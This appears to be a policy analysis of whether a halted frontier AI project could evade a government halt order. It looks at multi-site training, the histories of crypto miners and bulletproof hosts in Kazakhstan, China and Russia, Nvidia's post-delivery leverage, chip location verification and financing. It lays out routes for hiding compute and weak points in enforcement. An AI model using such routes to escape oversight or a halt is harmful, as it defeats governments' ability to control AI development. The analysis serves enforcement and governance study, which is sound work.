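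Sites can communicate less if each trains its own full copy of the model for many steps before they average the changes they have made. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind compress these changes and send them one part of the model at a time while training continues. They trained models with billions of weights to about the usual quality using roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. At four bits per change, each exchange for the trillion-weight model would be 500 gigabytes and take about 20 minutes on the same connection. If the sites trained for an hour between exchanges, the connection could keep up. It is unclear whether a model that large would still learn well with so few exchanges.

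Two results from 2026 came closer to real conditions. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Another group trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that volunteers connected over the internet. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. These runs make it plausible that a skilled team could link a handful of sites to train a model, but nobody has publicly done so at the scale of the Claude models.

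Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across several sites. Most of the machines only run the model on practice tasks and send back the attempts, so they need updated weights only from time to time and don't have to exchange data constantly. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on computers around the world. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a great deal without repeating pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A project that escaped with a strong model could therefore keep improving it at several small sites before it needed a large one.

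Four 18-megawatt sites with B300s would cut a run of 10²⁶ operations from 140 days to 35 if linking them caused no slowdown, and to about 44 if it slowed them by a fifth. The project would then have four hosts, perhaps in four countries, and any of them might discover the project's identity. Losing one site would remove a quarter of the project's computing power without ending the run. But every site would hold a full copy of the model, which the host or its government could seize.

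## How have permissive countries treated crypto miners and outlaw web hosts?

A private host is useful only while its host country leaves it alone. A large training run on one modest site takes four to eight months. No AI project has yet tested a permissive country's tolerance for that long, but crypto miners have. In mid-2021, China ordered its crypto-mining industry, the world's largest, to stop, and the owners had to move their machines abroad, hide them or sell them.

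### The flight from China

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks mining by hash rate, the number of guesses at the bitcoin puzzle that machines make each second. It gets the machines' locations from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings. The four pools had about 37% of the world's mining, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

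The first three columns below give Cambridge's figures. The last comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by the mining-services company Luxor. Luxor's method may differ from Cambridge's, so small changes between the last two columns mean little.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
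| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | under 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that worldwide mining fell by 38% in June 2021 and recovered by 20% over the next two months. By late December it was almost back to its level before China's ban (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022). Mining in the United States grew from 26 to 43 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second between June and August. Some of that growth must have come from new machines rather than Chinese ones, because American mining was already expanding before the ban. Still, a large part of the industry resettled in about six months, compared with the 16 months it took to convert the Helios mine for AI.

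The United States gained more Bitcoin mining than any of the permissive countries. Its share of the world total rose 21 percentage points between April 2021 and January 2022, while Kazakhstan's rose five. Many miners evidently preferred reliable courts and deep capital markets to loose rules. An AI project fleeing an order that the United States issued or supported couldn't move there.

### The miners who stayed

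Cambridge's figure of zero for China in July and August 2021 was probably wrong. In September, mining pools reported 22% of the world's mining from China. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so Cambridge's researchers think many miners had kept working and used foreign proxy servers to hide their locations. The data had also shown large shares for Ireland and Germany, where researchers knew of almost no mining.

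The ban must have made most Chinese miners switch off in June, because worldwide mining dropped, and hiding machines' locations behind proxies would not have caused that. Some miners later switched back on, using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

Five years later, miners are still operating in China. Philpot puts the country's mining at about 115 exahashes per second in mid-2026. Channels Television's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) cites a higher estimate from the data company CryptoQuant, 15% to 20% of the world total, and attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data center boom in some provinces. Police do raid miners, but ForkLog reports that analysts linked raids in Xinjiang in December 2025 to a fall of only 4%, from 125 to 120 exahashes per second.

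*从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (算力之心, 2026), a Chinese account of what miners learned abroad, reports that Canaan's newest mining machine uses 12.8 joules per trillion guesses. If every hidden machine were that efficient, 115 exahashes per second would take about 1,500 megawatts, as much as 80 AI sites of 18 megawatts each. The real figure is probably higher because many of the machines are older.

So a state with strong police and control of its grid has failed to find, or has chosen not to find, a very large illegal electrical load. This is somewhat encouraging for a project that hopes to go unnoticed. Miners can scatter their machines among thousands of sheds, and a project could hide practice runs for reinforcement learning in a similar way, but not ordinary training.

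### Kazakhstan's welcome and its end

Kazakhstan had spare coal power, empty Soviet-era factories, and a technology park, Astana Hub, whose members could import equipment duty-free. About 100 mining-related businesses registered there, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023). Some were hosting companies that plugged in machines owned by foreign clients, much as a colocation provider houses a customer's GPUs.

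Miners had been moving to Kazakhstan since 2017, but the Chinese ban caused a rush. Kazakhstan's electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, against a usual 1% to 2% a year, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*. Registered mines drew more than 600 megawatts. The minister of digital development estimated that unregistered ones, often hidden inside other businesses, drew more than 1,000 megawatts at their peak. The country had been exporting electricity, but it now had a shortage.

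Didar Bekbauov, who ran a hosting company called Xive, received a government inquiry about its operations in September 2021. The National's *Bitcoin mining boom fizzles out in Kazakhstan* (2021) reports that after Xive and three neighbors filled out the paperwork, they lost power about half the time, then 80% of the time, and after a few weeks had none. Bekbauov closed his larger site, which drew 10 megawatts. The authorities knew whom to disconnect because the miners had registered. Data Center Dynamics' *Report around 30 percent of legal crypto mining equipment leaves Kazakhstan* says that registered miners in general paid taxes and were easy targets for power cuts, while unregistered ones kept operating in basements and abandoned factories.

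In mid-October 2021, Kazakhstan's government announced that it would cut miners' electricity by 95%, according to Fortune (2021). It didn't do so at once, since Cambridge found mining only 9% lower in January 2022 than at its October peak. But the government changed the law so that KEGOC, the grid operator, could limit supply to miners during a shortage. In January 2022, protests over fuel prices grew into an uprising in which at least 225 people died, and a blackout then hit the south of the country. That month, the government cut miners off from the national grid.

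The authorities then closed more than 100 unregistered mines and seized thousands of machines. Astana Hub expelled its miners, and some, including Xive, had to pay tax on equipment they had imported duty-free years earlier. Political connections didn't protect miners for long either. A brother of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev, whose circle had lost power, was on the list of people who had "voluntarily" shut down hidden mines. A private host that relies on a well-connected patron runs the risk that the patron will lose power too.

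A Kazakh law that took effect in 2023 let miners stay, but on much worse terms. They needed licenses, could buy power from the national system only at auction, and had the lowest priority for it, according to CryptoSlate's *Kazakhstan’s Bitcoin mining industry has several challenges ahead*. They also had to sell some of their coins on local exchanges, with the required share rising to 75% by 2025. *Regulation and Supervision of Crypto Assets*, a technical note for the International Monetary Fund (Bains 2024), cites an official estimate that about 70% of mining companies had left. Philpot reports that Kazakhstan has now approved new tax exemptions for miners, so its policy may be reversing again.

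If a fleeing AI project had started training at a ready-to-use 18-megawatt site in Kazakhstan on June 1, 2021, a 140-day run on B300s would have ended on October 19, within days of the announced cut, and a 225-day run on H100s on January 12, 2022, in the month the government disconnected the miners, though neither run would have finished at Xive's site.

### Later hosts

Russia's reversal was faster still, though only partial. It legalized registered mining in November 2024, requiring miners to report their machines, their digital wallets and links through which officials could watch their pool accounts. In December, the government announced a ban in ten regions from January 2025 to March 2031, as 算力之心 recounts. The main reason was a shortage of electricity in those regions. Registered miners there had about two months of legal operation before the ban, while miners elsewhere could continue.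 Russia still ranks second in the world in crypto mining.

Ethiopia opened to miners in 2022, and its cheap hydropower attracted them. It stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025 because the grid had little spare capacity. Companies that already had permits kept them, and Ethiopian mining was 35% higher in mid-2026 than a year before. But these companies have not always had power. Daisy, the founder of an investment firm called JDK Capital, told a Hong Kong conference that during one period of rationing, supply fell suddenly to about 23% a day. Owners couldn't get their machines out of the country, so the machines sat idle.

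For an AI project, rationing on that scale would be almost as bad as a ban. If the site had power 23% of the time, a 140-day run would take more than 600 days, not counting time lost to restarts.

Paraguay has been the most stable of these hosts. Miners came for cheap power from the Itaipú dam, arriving in large numbers after the Chinese exodus. About three years later, in 2024, the state utility raised their rates. Lawmakers also considered a temporary ban but didn't pass it. Philpot ranks Paraguay fourth in the world for mining, with 26% more than a year earlier. He thinks Paraguay and Ethiopia have lasted as mining hosts because of cheap, reliable energy rather than friendly policy.

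Miners came to Kuwait uninvited for its heavily subsidized electricity. The government banned mining in 2023 and enforced the ban in the spring of 2025, after a power shortage. Officials looked for houses with abnormally high electricity use. The electricity ministry reported that demand in one district, Al-Wafrah, fell by more than half within a week of the raids. A utility can therefore find hidden loads quickly once asked to look.

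In all these countries, miners came under pressure because of strain on the grid. This partly favors a small fleeing project. An 18-megawatt site would have added about 1% to the more than 1,600 megawatts that Kazakhstan's miners drew, too little to cause a shortage by itself. But a small site can still lose power in a shortage that others cause, as Xive did. Governments also keep the means to cut off AI sites. A Texas law of June 2025 requires the largest new mines and data centers to be able to disconnect when the grid is short of power, and a utility could use that ability for other reasons.

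Crypto mining is a poor guide to how governments respond to diplomatic pressure, because few foreign governments cared whether Kazakhstan hosted miners. A halted AI project would attract far more attention. The United States has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion of its rules, and Malaysia has investigated a neocloud without being prompted by a power crisis.

### Moving on again

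Miners can try to move again when a host country turns against them. BigBlock Datacenter, a French-run mining company, learned from a friend in the Kazakh government that the crackdown was about to get worse. It packed its machines into a small truck and had a private driver take them to Siberia by a special road. Its cofounder, Sébastien Gouspillou, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that many colleagues lost their machines to customs on the way to Russia. Ukraine had seized a thousand of his own machines in 2018.

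A fleeing AI project that rents its GPUs can leave them behind and send its weights abroad. The host can't follow, because its money is invested in a building and equipment. A government therefore has much more leverage over the host than over the project, and a host that fears for its property may give up the tenant as soon as it receives an official letter. Being able to move helps the project only if it has a second host ready.

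### Sanctions on BitRiver

The United States has also acted directly against a mining host. On April 20, 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Treasury sanctioned BitRiver, which housed machines for foreign clients in Siberia and elsewhere. BitRiver was the first mining company Treasury had sanctioned. The order froze any assets BitRiver had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with it.

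According to CyberScoop, Treasury reasoned that such companies help Russia make money from its natural resources but need imported computers and payments in ordinary currency, "which makes them vulnerable to sanctions". The sanctions affected BitRiver's clients first. Compass Mining, an American broker that had placed customers' machines with BitRiver, cut ties with the company, and some customers sued because they couldn't get their hardware back.

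BitRiver itself stayed open for years, and Russian mining grew quickly. Cambridge recorded 8.7 exahashes per second in Russia in January 2022, and Philpot estimates 162 in mid-2026. That is about an eighteenfold increase, while worldwide mining grew about fivefold. Some of the difference may come from Cambridge and Philpot using different methods, but sanctions didn't stop the industry. Chinese manufacturers continued to supply machines, and the bitcoin network paid any miner who found a valid block.

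An AI host would find sanctions harder to survive than a crypto miner would. Most advanced GPUs come from an American company, and no network pays a GPU owner automatically. The host's tenant would have to find the money, and a bank or cryptocurrency dealer would have to convert it so the host could pay wages and electricity bills.

### HavenCo and CyberBunker

Bitcoin mining was legal in most of the countries that took it in. Some web hosts have gone further and offered to host customers that other governments wanted to shut down.

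HavenCo opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime antiaircraft platform seven miles off the British coast whose occupants had declared it a sovereign state. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) recounts that its American founders wanted to put servers beyond the reach of any other country. The company attracted hardly any customers. The platform depended on the outside world for fuel, supplies and its internet connection, and Britain already claimed the waters around it. In 2002, HavenCo fell out with Sealand's ruling family, which took over the business. The service went offline in 2008.

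Britain never had to raid HavenCo, which lasted eight years but only about two under the founders who had promised customers a haven. The founders knew the danger of relying on a local government. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a business is never secure if the government can change the laws under it, and legal worries were one reason the founders had earlier left the Caribbean island of Anguilla. On Sealand, they depended on a government that consisted of one family. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011), Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo took law "a bit too much for granted" while trying to undermine it. Even a data haven that rejects foreign law needs local law to protect its property and enforce its contracts.

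CyberBunker was more successful commercially. From 2013, a Dutchman named Herman-Johan Xennt ran it from a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany. Its customers included large online drug markets. German investigators watched it for several years before about 650 police officers raided it in September 2019. In December 2021, a court convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organization but acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes, because prosecutors hadn't shown that the defendants knew enough about particular offenses.

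CyberBunker operated for six years in Germany, a country with capable police and no sympathy for it. Investigators needed time to build a case against the host itself. A halt order would probably let a government shut down a host sooner, since it could seek an injunction without proving that the host was a criminal enterprise.

### Bulletproof hosts under sanctions

"Bulletproof" hosting companies rent out servers and ignore complaints and police requests. Several of the best known are Russian. Since 2025, the United States and its allies have sanctioned them for serving ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

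In 2022, Canadian police found an internet address belonging to Zservers, a web host from the Siberian city of Barnaul, on a ransomware suspect's laptop. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company in February 2025, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline that same week. Zservers had stayed in operation for more than two years after police first connected it to ransomware, and it suffered most where a hostile government could reach its machines.

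In April 2025, Russian police arrested the leaders of Aeza, a web host founded in St. Petersburg in 2021, in a case involving an online drug market. The United States sanctioned the company in July, and Aeza soon moved its internet addresses to a new British company called Hypercore. In November, the United States also sanctioned Hypercore and Media Land, another St. Petersburg host, whose owner had been in the business for more than a decade.

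Russia tolerated all three companies without promising to protect them, and a private host of a fleeing project would be in the same position. That tolerance lasted for years when the victims were abroad, but Aeza's leaders lost it once Russian police had a domestic reason to act. Sanctions made business more expensive and drove away lawful suppliers, but they seldom closed a host whose staff and servers were in a country that wouldn't cooperate.

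A web host can recover from disruptions that would shut down an AI host for good. Aeza could keep operating by changing the name attached to its IP addresses. A drug market that loses one server can restore a backup on another within hours. CyberBunker had about 400 servers. If each used half a kilowatt, together they needed about 200 kilowatts, or about 1% of the power of an 18-megawatt AI site. Any ordinary data center could house them without anyone there knowing what they were for.

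### How far the comparison holds

An AI cluster is much harder to replace than a mine. One dismantled facility in Kazakhstan had 10,500 machines drawing 35 megawatts, or about 300 machines per megawatt. If a machine costs $3,000, a megawatt of mining machines costs $900,000, while a megawatt of GPUs costs at least $25 million. An owner might accept the chance of losing a truckload of mining machines at a border, but the GPUs for an 18-megawatt site would be worth at least $450 million, and few lenders or insurers would take that risk.

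Hosts might take more risks for AI because it pays much better than mining. By Philpot's figures, miners in mid-2026 earned in the low $30s a day for each thousand trillion guesses per second their machines made. At $32 a day, a megawatt of the newest mining machines earns about $910,000 a year. CoreWeave earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or 11 to 13 times as much.

A government could take a useful share of that revenue. Kazakhstan's surcharge on registered miners was about $0.0023 per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $20,000 a year per megawatt. A 5% tax on AI revenue at CoreWeave's level would bring in at least $500,000 a year per megawatt, or $9 million from an 18-megawatt site. Miners gave Kazakhstan few other benefits. The 35-megawatt facility employed 70 people. Most of the coins went to owners abroad, and a trained model would be just as easy to send out of the country.

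Nine million dollars a year might well persuade a utility manager or a provincial governor to ask no questions. Hidden crypto mines in Kazakhstan kept their protectors for years while earning much less per megawatt. But the same amount is small for a national government that exports to the United States or borrows from international banks.

The argument from high revenue also has a weakness, because the government would collect the same tax from a lawful AI tenant. It gains from tolerating a fleeing project only if the project pays more than that tenant would, or if no lawful tenant wants the site. In crowded Johor, the government could evict the project and expect another tenant to replace it.

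The extra money would matter most in countries that lawful customers avoid. Wei Zhenyu, who runs the mining company MaxBit Power in Russia, told the Hong Kong conference that war and sanctions had left a gap in the market there and that a well-placed data center might pay for itself in about eight months. That is a businessman's forecast, and a host there would have to get its GPUs despite US export controls, because Russia is under a US arms embargo.

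## What hold does the chip vendor keep over a host after delivery?

Hosts in most permissive countries, unlike those in Russia, can buy GPUs lawfully, though some orders need a US license. They depend on the seller, usually Nvidia, for repairs and for their next order. The seller can do a lot of harm to a company that wants to keep buying, but much less to a cluster that is already running.

### Before delivery

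Companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers built with Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia still controls where the servers go. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in November to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

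The halt came a week after new US rules took effect. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to those four countries or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A small cloud in Johor that needed another thousand GPUs for a fleeing project would have been unable to get them, even if it had never broken a rule.

When chips are scarce, Nvidia can hurt a customer without refusing its order, by serving others first. ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) describes a congressional bill that would have required chip sellers to fill American orders before foreign ones. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to have it taken out of that year's defense bill. Nvidia now says it has always supported "first and best access" for customers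 in the United States and allied countries. Even without such a law, a small host in a permissive country would be near the back of the queue for chips.

Resellers and clouds also compete for places in Nvidia's partner program, which they could lose by embarrassing Nvidia. Waiting for chips also makes a business more willing to accept monitoring. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller that has won an award in the program, has its Asian hub in Malaysia. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, complained to Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face a new layer of compliance. But he said his company would gladly install Nvidia's tracking software if that helped get orders approved.

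Nvidia has also cut off individual customers, including Megaspeed. These measures don't take away the machines a host already has, so they work best as a threat to a company that hopes to grow.

### What a running cluster needs

After the servers are installed, Nvidia and the server makers still provide several kinds of support, but a cluster can run for a long time without most of it.

| Supplied after delivery | If the supply stops | Needed to keep running? |
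|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs and spare GPUs | The cluster shrinks as chips die | Yes, over several years |
| Spare switches and network cables | One failed switch can cut off many servers | Yes, unless the host has a stock |
| Technical support | The host's own engineers have to find every fault | Depends on the engineers |
| Firmware and driver updates | Installed versions keep working, bugs included | No |
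| Paid software licenses | The host switches to free software | Rarely |
| New models of GPU | The host falls behind its competitors | No |

Firmware is the software built into the hardware, and a driver lets the operating system use the GPU. Neither stops working when a newer version comes out. New AI software will eventually require a newer driver, but a project in the middle of a training run has good reason not to change its software. The bigger danger is that security holes stay unpatched, because a fleeing project would be an obvious target for its home state's hackers.

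Nvidia gives away its drivers and CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use its GPUs. It charges for software packages that come with support and for some tools that divide one GPU among several customers. A host that rents out whole servers can manage without the paid products.

Losing technical support would hurt weak hosts most. Neoclouds that don't know InfiniBand well would most need Nvidia's help when the network failed, and they are also the most likely to have empty machines the project could use.

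### Servicing and the law

So far, repairs and support have been a matter of contract, but the US government could make them illegal. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) suggests how. The guidance, issued on May 31, confirms that exporters need a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. This applies wherever the company operates, so it covers a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia.

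BIS said that "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise follow the rules need not, "until further notice", stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips that such companies had already installed.

BIS said that operators may continue for now, which implies that it could tell them to stop. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in a law firm commentary, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that BIS didn't define "bona fide" operators or say when it would give further notice. A host covered by the guidance therefore can't be sure of getting a broken server repaired next year.

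The guidance doesn't cover a host with no parent in those countries. But US export rules already forbid anyone to service a controlled item they know was exported illegally, and BIS could impose similar limits on a host it had blacklisted. Nvidia and its server makers would then have to stop helping the host, whatever their contracts said. Congress is considering the same approach for chipmaking machines. Faisal reports that under the proposed MATCH Act, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

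A ban on using the chips would be harder to enforce than a ban on servicing them, which Nvidia can obey by doing nothing. To enforce a ban on use, somebody in the host country would have to turn off the machines.

### How long a cluster lasts without spares

The best-known public record of GPU faults comes from Meta, which trained the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists every interruption over 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected ones, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72.

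Those 220 faults occurred over about 885,000 GPU-days, or 0.091 faults per GPU per year. If every fault destroyed a chip and the host had no replacements, the share of chips left after *t* years would be e^(−0.091*t*), which is 91% after one year, 83% after two and 76% after three.

The real losses would be smaller, because Meta counted job interruptions, not dead chips. Technicians can clear many faults by restarting the server or reseating a part. A GPU can also stop using a few bad memory cells and keep running, and one faulty chip can appear in the count several times. Meta didn't report how many of the 220 interruptions led it to replace a GPU.

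But a host could lose more than the dead chips. H100s usually come eight to a server, and a training job generally needs all eight. Unless technicians can move good GPUs from one broken server into another, one dead chip makes the other seven in its server useless. The table shows how large this loss could be. The one-in-three figure is only an illustration.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
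|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault destroys a chip; technicians refill broken servers | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| One fault in three destroys a chip; technicians refill broken servers | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Every fault destroys a chip; each dead chip disables its server | 48% | 23% | 11% |
| One fault in three destroys a chip; each dead chip disables its server | 78% | 62% | 48% |

Competent technicians with no spare parts would thus do better than incompetent ones whose chips were three times as reliable.

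Cutting off spare parts would delay a single training run but almost certainly wouldn't stop it. At the 18-megawatt site with H100s, the 225-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 227 days if one fault in three destroys a chip and the technicians refill the servers. It would take 232 days if every fault destroys a chip, and 298 days in the worst case, where every fault disables a whole server for good.

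These estimates could be too optimistic for other reasons. Fifty-four days is too short to show how chips age. Power supplies, pumps and switches fail too, although a host can buy many of those parts from other companies. Nvidia's newer 72-GPU racks could be harder to keep running, because a host would have to combine parts from several racks whenever one failed. Operators seldom publish how many chips they replace, so it is hard to say whether the current generation lasts longer than Meta's H100s did.

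### How location verification works

A vendor could also track where its chips are. The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100*t* kilometers away, because the signal travels there and back. An answer that reaches Singapore within one millisecond could come from Johor but not from China. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Timings from several landmarks narrow down the chip's location.

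The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method also can't show who is using the chip. A skilled adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, for example by extracting its key and putting that key in another machine.

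CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) concludes that combining timing checks with physical inspections is the best available approach, at a feasible but not trivial cost. CSET's researchers expect the checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they think policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings.

Nvidia's version is a free program called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to see all their GPUs in one place, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the program estimates location from data the servers report and from communication delays. According to Voltgrid News, only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can produce the signed reports, so a cluster of H100s couldn't.

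The program was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, so that they can prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where. The program covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia didn't give a start date or explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Refusing would presumably endanger future orders. Nvidia also continues to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

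The vendor's hold may matter little to a fleeing project that rents GPUs where they already stand. The host bought the chips for a building in Johor and they are still there, so a location check would find nothing wrong. Such a check would be a much bigger problem for a project that tried to take its chips with it, or for a host that bought chips from a dealer in another country.

### The bills in Congress

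The Chip Security Act would make this kind of checking a legal requirement. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require exporters to secure advanced chips with some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the text and stresses that the department could choose among several mechanisms.

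The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, included among those choices periodic inspections, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timing checks through a trusted landmark server. So the act could become law without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a dishonest owner could hide things beforehand.

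The industry has resisted the tracking requirements. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two and a half weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

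By early December 2026, the act was close to passage as part of the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee first backed it and related measures on December 3. Faisal writes that his was the last approval needed, that leaders of both chambers had already agreed, and that the full text was due within days. Congress had not yet voted.

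If the one-year deadline survives, the requirement might not take effect until late 2027. The committee's version applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out already installed chips until their owner sells or moves them.

Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. That would give the United States a direct hold over a running cluster, which it doesn't get from knowing the cluster's location.

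### Remote shut-off switches

Nvidia has publicly rejected that kind of control. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and argued that any such feature would give hackers a way in.

The argument is serious because anyone who stole the means to send Nvidia's shut-off command, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, could use it too. Nvidia's chips run in hospitals, banks and government agencies, so a thief could shut down many lawful users' chips at once. Foreign customers would also have reason to buy elsewhere, since a future American government could use the switch against them in a trade dispute.

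Foster's proposal avoids part of this objection because owners would know about the operating license when they bought the chips. But if chips had to renew their licenses regularly, a fault or an attack on the licensing system could still stop lawful work. A license checked only when the chips first connected wouldn't help against a host that took in a fleeing project later.

There is currently no public evidence that Nvidia can remotely switch off a customer's GPUs. Anyone who wants to stop a cluster still has to persuade or force its operators to shut it down.

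### Nvidia's stakes in neoclouds

Nvidia also has financial ties to some of its customers. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia must buy whatever computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026, Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. Nvidia has also invested in Firmus, and it disclosed in November 2025 that it had guaranteed a partner's data center lease, with up to $860 million at risk.

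As a minority shareholder, Nvidia can't normally order a neocloud to drop a customer. But a neocloud that expects more money from Nvidia is unlikely to risk that money for one customer, especially one evading a halt order. CoreWeave also has one less reason to take such a customer, because Nvidia has agreed to pay for any capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

These arrangements favor the larger neoclouds, which are unlikely hosts. A small company in a permissive country probably has no investment or guarantee from Nvidia to lose, so it is less tied to Nvidia, but it has a weaker claim on scarce chips.

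### Other sources of chips

A host that Nvidia had cut off could turn to AMD, whose newest GPUs can also train large models. But AMD is also an American company, and US export controls apply to chips above certain levels of performance, whoever designed them. If the US government had asked Nvidia to stop supplying a host, AMD would surely get the same request. The project would also have to adapt any software written for CUDA before it could run on AMD's chips.

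Huawei, the Chinese company, is the main supplier outside American control. Its Ascend chips need their own software, and Chinese customers want most of what it can make. The United States has also tried to keep the chips out of other countries. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could break US export rules, because their makers had probably relied on American technology, which brings the chips under the foreign direct product rule. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install Huawei's chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement.

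A host that already does no business with Americans has less to fear from such warnings. But China's government could tell Huawei whom to supply, so the host would depend on Beijing instead of Washington. If Beijing approved the sale because it wanted the project to continue, the project would in effect have a state sponsor.

Second-hand Nvidia chips are the easiest way around a refusal, because the buyer needs only a willing seller. Some could come onto the market in Southeast Asia if Chinese tenants leave. But US export controls still apply after the first sale, so a dealer may need a license to send the chips to another country or even to resell them within the same country. The buyer may also get no warranty and can't tell how heavily the previous owner used the chips.

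Many dealers ignore the rules. CSET's researchers call it "indisputable" that chips reach countries where the United States doesn't allow them, though nobody knows how many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that smugglers take servers with its chips into China. A host looking for a few hundred replacement GPUs could probably find them if it paid enough. Equipping a whole 18-megawatt site this way would take nearly 13,000 H100s and a network to connect them, and the sellers would have to keep an order that large secret.

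## Who pays for a host's machines, and could they pull out?

Nvidia loses much of its leverage over a host once its chips are running, but the lenders who financed them keep a claim on them until the host repays the loan. Few neoclouds could buy 10,000 GPUs with their own money, so they borrow against the machines and the customer contracts that will pay for them. A host with such a loan would usually have to get its lenders' consent to take in a fleeing project or hide the project from them.

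### Where the money comes from

Neoclouds usually borrow for their machines through a delayed-draw term loan. Lenders commit a sum, and the neocloud draws it in stages as servers arrive and repays it from what customers pay to rent them. In March 2026, CoreWeave arranged to borrow $8.5 billion this way. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, calls it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating, which means rating agencies consider default unlikely. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the debt, so the lenders were probably relying on Meta at least as much as on the chips.

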